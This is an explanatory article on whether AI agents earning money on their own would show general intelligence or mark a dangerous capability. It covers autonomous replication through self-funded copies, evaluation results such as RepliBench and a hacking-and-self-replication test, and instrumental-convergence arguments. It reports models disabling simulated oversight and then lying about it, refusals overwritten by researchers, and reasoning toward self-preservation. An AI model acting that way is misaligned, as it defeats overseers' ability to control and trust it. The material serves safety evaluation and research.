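# Autonomous money-making by AI as a test of generality and as a dangerous capability

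## Two reasons to ask whether an AI can earn its own money

Autonomous money-making by AI means that an AI system earns more than it spends in a real economy while people make none of the decisions. It comes up in two mostly separate debates. The first is about whether today's methods of building AI can lead to general competence, and some doubters have said that money-making would change their minds. In the second, specialists who test AI systems for hazards worry that a system could pay for its own computing power and so keep running without anyone's support.

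Suppose a company gives an AI system a bank account with a few thousand dollars, a web browser, an email address and one instruction, to make money. Nobody steps in after that. Six months later the balance has doubled, and the money came from customers who paid for something they wanted. Two observers draw different conclusions, both consistent with this result. One says it shows that general AI is possible with current methods. The other says the system has crossed a safety limit, and that its developer should have known this before giving it access to a bank account.

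### Agents, scaling and generality

The system in this example is an agent, which is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) running in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. The model writes a proposed action, such as an email to a supplier. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next action. The scaffold also supplies the tools, keeps notes for the model to consult later, and stores the standing instructions.

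A test always measures the model and the scaffold together. An agent that loses money may have a weak model, or a decent model and a scaffold that keeps dropping the price list. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how it deals with this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the main set, six times per task.

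Scaling means adding computing power, data and training to the current kind of model, without any new basic method. Generality means competence across many unfamiliar kinds of task, including kinds absent from the system's training. People who expect scaling to produce generality point to test scores that have climbed for years. Doubters reply that the scores climbed fastest where developers trained hardest, and some evidence supports them. The research institute Epoch AI found a recent speed-up in AI progress on three measures, but its paper *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Progress may not have sped up in the same way where correctness is harder to verify.

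An argument like this can go on indefinitely, because each side can explain almost any result after the fact. A signpost is meant to prevent this. It is an observable result, named in advance, that would count for or against a view about where AI is heading. It is useful only to the extent that it is more likely under one view than under its rivals.

Some people look to profit as a sign of AI progress partly because they trust markets more than the AI industry. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology, himself included, prefer market indicators, while those who expect limitless prosperity or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. An agent's own earnings are a market indicator for that particular agent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed the best-known such test in 2023, and the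 idea has since spread into academic writing. *Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026), a paper on teaching people to design agents as economic actors, counts an agent as economically capable if it can generate value, and ultimately profit, from limited starting resources within legal and institutional constraints.

### Dangerous capabilities and propensities

The second reason comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something that would enable severe harm, either because a person misuses the system or because the system pursues its own goals. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early statement of the approach, gives deception, cyber offense and weapons design as examples. It also warns that developers could train such skills into a general-purpose model unintentionally, which is a large part of the reason to test for them. Earning money counts as a dangerous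 capability because it is part of what evaluators call autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI funds and runs further copies of itself.

The same paper treats a model's propensity to cause extreme harm as a separate matter that needs separate tests. Capability is what a system is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A driving examiner checks whether someone can handle a car at motorway speed. An insurer uses a record of fines and claims to judge whether that person tends to speed when unsupervised, and neither check can replace the other.

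*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capabilities, which affect what hazards a system could pose, from propensities, which affect how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. It says that the science of measuring both is at an early stage and that current tests cannot, in general, rule out a given harmful capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "unconstrained autonomy" among the capabilities that need assessment and says that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. A money-making test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

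An agent's propensities, such as its appetite for risk, also affect whether it makes money, even if it is capable. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a formal way of measuring propensities. It tests risk aversion by offering a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. An agent could calculate these and still take the 1% chance every time, and it would do badly in business. The paper reports that, among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. An evaluator who concludes that an agent went broke because it lacked ability may therefore be wrong, since the cause may be its propensities.

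The "safety limit" in the opening example corresponds to what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a capability threshold, a predefined model capability at which developers deem additional safety measures necessary. Capability thresholds are practical because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. The blogger Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI still released the model in November 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

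Neither of those thresholds concerns money, but they show how the second observer's reading differs in kind from the first's. The first observer treats money-making as a signpost, meant to change opinions about where AI is heading, while the second treats it as a threshold that should change what a developer does next.

### Where models stand in late 2026

Many of the older benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the strongest models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of the previous Astra model, claims scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Tests based on office work leave more room for improvement. On one that uses real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered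 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

METR tried to build a measure on which AI systems would not reach the top score so quickly. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long their successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that estimates an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes humans. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

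The last of those figures had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, introduces a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, so the exact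 figure is less reliable than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

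METR says that its time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can operate alone, so a week-long horizon does not mean that an agent can run a business for a week. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. When a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for a business because trying again does not help with tasks that always fail.

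Judgment seems to be one weak spot. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may be closing, since the summary describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". It does not explain how designs could be borderline acceptable but not useful.

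Figures from real workplaces are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

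Some of this gap comes from measuring a task's length by how long METR's human testers take to finish it. The testers are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An insider would finish sooner, so the same task would count as shorter. Naam acknowledges this but argues that the gap is too large for it to be the whole explanation.

Any of these numbers may soon be out of date. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October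 2026* (2026).

### From exams to markets

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's original tasks using METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. A computer scores every task automatically, and no other autonomous agents take part. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

Earning money reverses each of these conditions. Customers judge the work and need not explain their judgment. Suppliers and competitors have their own plans. The budget runs down whether or not the agent makes progress, and money lost on a bad order can't be recovered. Much of the work is also deciding what to do, whereas an exam candidate is given the questions.

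Money is also a useful measure because the final balance is easy to check, even though no one can say in advance what the right moves are. The test can therefore be open-ended without needing a panel of judges. But results come slowly and depend a lot on luck. Running a shop may also be less demanding than it sounds. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, and a year of selling things online could be mostly small, separate jobs. How much those jobs affect one another, through stock, reputation and debts, depends on the business.

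The two observers looking at the bank statement still have two questions to settle. The first is how far the ability that would persuade a doubter about generality overlaps with the ability that would let an AI support itself without human funding. The second is whether passing the test should change what people believe about scaling, what developers and governments do about safety, or both.

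## Earning money as proof of generality

One argument for treating profit as evidence of generality is that running a business involves many different tasks. Someone selling kitchen scales online has to guess what people will buy, find a factory, notice when a shipment is worse than the sample, deal with a customer who claims a parcel never arrived, and keep enough cash for the next order. An agent that did all this profitably for months would probably not be relying on one specialized skill. The simplest explanation would be that it can work out what to do in unfamiliar situations.

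Researchers were looking for tests of this kind long before language models could attempt them. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) listed eight characteristics that a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should have to "weed out most narrow AI approaches", meaning systems that do one task well but cannot apply the skill elsewhere. The environment should be open, so that an agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Other agents should affect how well it does. Tasks can be new, and the agent has to keep operating over a long period. The article adds that nobody should have to reprogram the agent for each new task.

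To make money in a real market, an agent has to adapt when platforms change their fees or factories close. It also has to deal with some suppliers and customers who gain by cheating it, whereas nobody who writes an exam question profits from a wrong answer. Because a price set in March affects how much cash is left in June, the agent has to plan over months, notice its own mistakes and recover from them.

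Developers would also find it hard to train a model for all this in advance. Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, points out that if a computer task takes two hours, the model has to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it succeeded. He expects this to slow training. It can take months to find out whether a business works, and a successful one attracts imitators, so the same plan may fail the second time. Developers can train models on simulated shops, but real suppliers and customers will do things the simulation's designers didn't anticipate. And because the market determines the result, developers cannot choose test questions that suit their model.

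### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of judging AI by paid work is older than this argument. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for a human. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, Nilsson wrote that to pass his test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

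Nilsson took his examples from a job-listing service with more than 1,500 occupations. The sample in his lecture slides, Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, includes paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, tour guide, and marriage and family counselor. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

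Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each job, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He also relaxed the test to require only the capability to automate a job, whether or not any employer went ahead, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He did so partly because he thought many present-day jobs would probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

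Nilsson's insistence on many jobs guards against a mistake that AI researchers have made before, which is to assume that a particular task requires general intelligence when it can be done without it. MIRI gives the example of the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. Computers overtook the best human players about two decades later but could do little else. In the 1960s, driverless cars might have looked like an even better sign of general intelligence, because a car has to act quickly in a complicated and uncertain world. But Google made its early driverless cars work partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand.

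### Suleyman's $100,000

Suleyman's test, which he set out in a 2023 column, involves one business instead of thousands of jobs. An AI would be given $100,000 and told to make $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months", according to the column as quoted in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

The agent first researches what might sell and comes up with an original product. It then draws up the design, finds a manufacturer on a site such as Alibaba, writes a listing, and sells the item on Amazon or Walmart.com, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023). It would also have to negotiate contracts, deal with warehouses and shippers, and run the marketing.

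Suleyman said that to pass, an AI would have to go beyond the kind of strategy and copywriting that GPT-4 had produced for the writer Jackson Fall. Earlier that year, Fall had given GPT-4 a budget of $100 and told it to act as an entrepreneur. It told him to buy a cheap web domain and set up a site about eco-friendly products, which would earn commission on sales.

Suleyman's conditions require a much higher return than the definition of autonomous money-making does, since a tenfold gain in a few months is far more than most competent businesspeople ever achieve. But they allow more human involvement, because he asked only for "minimal oversight" and imagined companies in which a small team of managers would still check and implement what the AI did.

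Suleyman originally offered the test as a measure of whether a machine could have a meaningful impact on the world, not as proof of general intelligence. He wrote that "we don't want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such". He called the capability that interested him "artificial capable intelligence" and considered it a nearer and more useful goal than AGI. Anyone who claims that profit proves generality therefore has to argue for it separately, although Suleyman has since moved closer to that view. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reports that in January 2026 Suleyman described artificial capable intelligence as the next big milestone on the way to AGI.

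By then the wording had also changed, and the test was whether an agent could take $100,000 "and legally turn it into $1 million". The word "legally" rules out fraud, which is one of the quicker ways to multiply money but doesn't show whether the agent can make something people want. However, the shorter wording doesn't mention a product, so an agent could try to pass by trading shares, which takes a much smaller range of skills than running a shop.

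Suleyman, who devised the best-known money-making test, expects AI to pass it, and he now runs the AI division of Microsoft, which sells AI. In June 2023 he expected an AI to pass within two years, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024 he said that AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, according to a news report reposted as *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. The two years ran out in mid-2025, and in January 2026 he still named the test as something to watch for. He expected a pass during 2026, according to Stellar Moments, a site that summarizes interviews. In a Financial Times interview quoted in Faster, Please!'s *AI's superintelligence gamble*, he also predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar computer work within 12 to 18 months.

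### What skeptics have asked for

The more prominent skeptics have mostly asked for proof other than earning money. Hanania's preference for market indicators comes close to a demand for profit, but he means markets in general and has not challenged an agent to start a business.

Patel's doubts concern employment. He spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, but their failure to improve bothered him more. A human editor notices what audiences like, thinks about mistakes and gets better over months, while a model needs longer and longer instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and expecting the next one to play from written notes alone.

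Models do adapt within a session. After Patel rejected and rewrote four paragraphs of a draft, the model's suggestions would improve. But the model lost that understanding when the session ended. Some scaffolds save a written summary, which he considers too brittle for work that depends on unstated knowledge. He had seen a coding agent undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

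He concluded that models without this ability, known as continual learning, could do many separate tasks but could not replace employees. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing invoices by email. His date was 2032 for an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and his audience as well as a person would.

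Two AI researchers replied to the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt disputed the idea that models cannot learn as people do. He argued that people on the job notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could in principle work the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He added that lack of learning on the job was often not the main obstacle, since coding agents in mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours, which is too little time for anyone to learn very much.

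Patel had not changed his mind by December 2025. AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers and spreadsheets. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. But a company that expects continual learning soon might still pay for practice now so that it has a product to sell in the meantime.

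Running a business for months would test an AI's ability to learn on the job, which Patel finds missing, because an owner has to learn which supplier is always late and why customers return things. An agent might get by with good notes if those lessons are easy to write down. However, Patel has asked for an AI that can do an employee's job rather than run a business.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of current AI methods, has published several lists of tests for AI. The test closest to a job is in Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), which asks for an AI that can work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The same list asks for more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code written from a plain-language description. In a later essay, Marcus doubted that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to drive reliably in a new place or learn almost any new video game within hours.

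Marcus's bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is more ambitious. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists the tasks, which include writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. Many of these would be worth money, but the bet doesn't require anyone to sell them. Marcus wants evidence of understanding and adaptability, and a panel of judges decides the outcome.

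Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, reject the search for a decisive test. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a company's claim to have built AGI, by whatever definition, gives businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. Economic effects depend on how AI spreads through industries, which requires many complementary innovations. In slides on AI and law, Narayanan remarks that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. He uses different measures at different stages, from benchmarks for new methods to economic indicators once people and firms have adapted. He would presumably learn more from a change in an industry's productivity than from one agent's earnings.

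### Starting a business and doing a job

The strong form of the economic test requires an AI to start a business and profit from it, as in Suleyman's test. The weak form requires it to do paid remote work as well as a person. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a version of the weak form, the Economic Turing Test, proposed by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. An agent passes the test for a given job if it does the work and an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once agents passed for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

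Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in profits. METR classes this among definitions that focus on economic effects rather than capabilities. A company could reach that figure by selling a useful product to enough people, without an AI agent making any business decisions.

An employee, human or AI, needs to understand instructions, meet someone else's standard and improve with feedback. To pass the test across many jobs, an agent also needs a wide range of skills. But the employer finds the customers, decides what is worth doing, pays for mistakes and can say what went wrong. In the strong form of the test, the agent has to do these things itself. It chooses a product without knowing whether anyone wants it, works out how much to risk on it, judges whether to trust a stranger, and decides when to abandon a plan that is not working.

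That makes the strong form harder in some ways and easier in others. An owner can pick a trade that suits its abilities and pay freelancers for the rest, while an employee has to do what the job requires. An agent could therefore run a profitable shop and still be a poor video editor. The strong form is also not a fair minimum for general intelligence. According to the Language Log post, many intelligent people would do badly at product development or never want to try it. People in other professions could just as reasonably choose managing a lawsuit or running a psychology experiment as the test.

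Even a real profit can come from luck, a narrow trick or hidden human help. A commenter on the same post suggested novelty gifts, where almost everything fails but one hit can make a fortune. Hackaday, a technology site, joked that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds could probably reach $1 million given enough time for the investment to grow, though not within Suleyman's few months. A person might also be quietly correcting the agent's worst decisions. Testers can address much of this by running the agent many times, reporting failures as well as successes, and publishing a record of all human help. They can also change the product and the market between runs, so that a trick that works in only one trade stops making money. Marcus and Brundage's bet similarly excludes systems built for a single task. If the agent still made money across many unrelated trades, its method would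 work on unfamiliar problems, which is close to what generality means.

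## Earning money as a dangerous capability

Safety evaluators have treated earning money as a possible danger since 2023, usually as one part of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The definition of ARA comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a study by METR, which was then called ARC Evals. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

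- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online;
- spend money or other resources on additional computing power;
- set up its weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognize when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so replication means copying a large file to another machine and starting the model there with a scaffold.

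Money comes first on the list and can pay for much of the rest, although the words "or other resources" also cover an agent that gets computing power some other way. Crime counts as a source of income because evaluators want to know what a system could do, legally or illegally. The ability to change strategy matters because no income is permanent. If a freelancing site bans the agent's account, or a competitor makes its product worthless, the agent has to find other work before its money runs out.

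An agent with all four abilities resembles a business that can open branches. It earns more than its upkeep costs, buys computing power with the surplus, and sets up a copy that can do the same.

### Why the definition leaves out escape

ARA does not include breaking out of the developer's computers, so a system could have all four abilities and still be unable to get its weights out of the data center. Kinniment and colleagues left escape out because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights, in which case the system would already be outside. A thief could also fine-tune the system (train it a little further) to bring out abilities that its developer had tried to suppress.

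Some developers publish their models' weights, so no one needs to steal them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. It also says that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. If the gap between open and closed models holds, a downloadable model capable of ARA would follow the first closed one within a year, even if the closed one never escaped.

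### Why self-funding copies make harm hard to limit

Kinniment and colleagues argue that once a system is capable of ARA, it may become much harder to put an upper limit on what it could do. Evaluators normally watch one agent attempt a task for a few minutes or hours, but a group of copies that paid for itself might run for years and grow to thousands or millions.

Whether the copies can keep multiplying depends on whether they make a profit. Suppose ten copies each cost $1,000 a month to run. If each earns $900, the group loses $1,000 a month and stops when its savings run out. If each earns $1,100, the group has $1,000 left over, enough to run an eleventh copy for a month. If the group kept growing by 10% a month, it would reach about 3,000 copies in five years.

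Real growth would probably slow well before that. Thousands of copies selling the same service would push down its price, and banks, cloud companies or the police might shut many of them down. But an evaluator could not tell from testing a single agent when this would happen. Starting funds limit how long a system can run only until it can support itself. After that, the limits come from markets and from people's efforts to stop it, which are much harder to estimate.

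The copies could also spend money to become more capable. They might fine-tune themselves, write better scaffolds or even train more advanced successors, and might concentrate on a dangerous field such as bioweapons design. Even crude harms such as blackmail become serious when enough copies take part.

### The 2023 trial

Kinniment and colleagues also tested how close the models of the time came to ARA. They built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 (one of them pre-release) and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest scaffold let the model run commands on a computer and record its reasoning, while the others also let it browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself. Each agent attempted each of twelve tasks once, for a total of 48 runs.

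The tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to carrying out a simulated online fraud against a volunteer. Others included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a small language model on a rented server, and ensuring that the agent would restart after a crash. The study tested skills that a self-supporting agent would probably need, but no task required an agent to find a customer or earn money.

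All the tasks were meant to be easier than ARA, so an agent capable of ARA should solve most or all of them. Failing them was therefore good evidence that an agent was not capable of ARA, but passing them would have been much weaker evidence that it was.

According to the published table of results, the agents completed nine of the 48 runs, all on four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles, and looking up an election result on Wikipedia. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but then got stuck trying to find its own credentials. On the restart task, the Claude agent guessed wrongly where its own program was, then ran a command that would have shut the program down if it had been on that machine. For one agent, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop.

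The models sometimes refused a task as unethical. A human overseer then replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the agent continue. This made sense in a study of ability, but it means the results cannot show what the models were inclined to do.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of ARA. But the next generation of models might have 100 times as much effective computing power behind it, and they warned that the tests gave little assurance about those models unless developers also tested them partway through training. Even without a new model, better scaffolds or fine-tuning might make a large difference. They had seen a possible example in GPT-4, whose released version completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful and harmless, not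 to replicate.

### Later measurements

Google tested for a similar ability, which it called "self-proliferation", in the same year. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, cites METR's study and describes giving agents difficult tasks that involved acquiring resources and improving themselves. Google did not find that the agents were close to succeeding on most of these tasks.

Scores have risen sharply since then. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench that measure skills needed for self-replication. On 11 of them, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These 11 cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. RepliBench tasks include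 buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services run on their customers. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's report draws on two years of government-led testing.

The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and staying there, so money was not the main obstacle in these tests. But the institute says the tests simplify the real actions and warns that success in them does not guarantee success outside. It thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

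An agent that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks also has a much lower chance of completing the whole process. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, assuming that success at one stage doesn't affect the next and that it gets one attempt at each. An agent with money left could try again, and it might need to succeed only once.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists identity checks among the steps toward renting computing power that models could not reliably complete. Banks and cloud companies run these checks, so an agent's chance of passing depends partly on how strict those companies choose to be.

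The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures probably understate what current models can do. Newer evidence is more about self-replication than about earning money. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) describes a test in which an agent broke into another computer and set up a working copy of itself, which then did the same to the next computer. An agent that can steal computing power doesn't need an income to pay for it, so a poor result on a money-making test cannot rule out replication.

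*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, treats findings like these as evidence about component abilities. It concludes that current capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control, in which humans can no longer steer or stop an AI system.

A review published in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about how much is known. It examined 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered all of it, and would carry over to real conditions. The two studies of autonomous replication disagreed. Pan and colleagues found that models could copy themselves in a few integrated scenarios, while Black and colleagues, who introduced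 RepliBench, found that models fell short on many of the separate skills.

Uuk and colleagues therefore rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". The rating describes how good and consistent the evidence is, not how likely the ability is, and covers models available up to mid-2025. The most important gap for self-support is that neither study showed an agent continuing without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, including the need to acquire resources.

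They also suggest that researchers may never be able to responsibly get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of self-replication, for example, would involve letting an AI replicate in the outside world. Of the four abilities in the definition of ARA, earning money is probably the easiest to test safely under real conditions, because a company can give an agent a real bank account and real customers, keep it within the law, and stop it at any time.

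### Would an AI seek money on its own?

An AI might try to support itself because a person told it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people with malicious intent and people who think humans should have less control over AI. A more disputed possibility is that an AI would seek money because it would help with some other goal. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its trends report that it had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

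The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom held that some things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad, 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. Bostrom's examples include self-preservation and acquiring resources. Money is also useful for many goals, since an AI could spend it on laboratory work to cure a disease or on computing power to win at chess.

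*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarizes a mathematical version of this argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as its average value to an agent across a wide range of possible goals. They proved that, in many kinds of environment, the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead to high-power situations.

Suppose an agent can go through a door on the left, which leads to one outcome, or a door on the right, which leads to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most, the right-hand door is the better choice three times out of four. Having money is like being behind the right-hand door, because the agent can later spend it on many different things.

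Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this sort of worry wrongly treats machines like animals. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, and that a machine need not have one unless someone builds it in. The usual reply is computer scientist Stuart Russell's line, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way, even without a built-in drive to survive. In the same way, an agent might look for money because it didn't have enough to finish a job.

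Russell's reply rebuts the claim that self-preservation needs a special drive, but it shows only that the robot has a reason to preserve itself, and that reason may be weak. A robot that only has to deliver one cup of coffee has little use for a million dollars.

Thorstad distinguishes having a use for something from pursuing it. He has plenty of uses for money, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might also have several goals, some of which might rule out theft or fraud. The argument for catastrophe also requires a much stronger motive than wanting some money. The AI would have to want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem establishes this.

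Part of Thorstad's case is that language models understand well what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumors in order to run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. However, a sensible answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Few people would give an agent such an instruction, so these tests do not show how it would behave under ordinary instructions either.

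Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, objects that arguments for instrumental convergence depend on how one specifies the distribution of an AI's possible goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of instrumental convergence, responds to this criticism. In the example of the two doors, the agent was more likely to choose the right-hand door because all four outcomes were equally likely to be its favorite. If its developers have trained it to want the outcome on the left, the extra options on the right are worth nothing to it. Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, although they may not get the goals they intended.

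*The Veto Variable* replies that its argument does not rely on any distribution of goals. It adds that even Gallow's analysis finds a bias toward "choices which afford more choices later on", and gaining money is a clear example. But it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough for a prediction.

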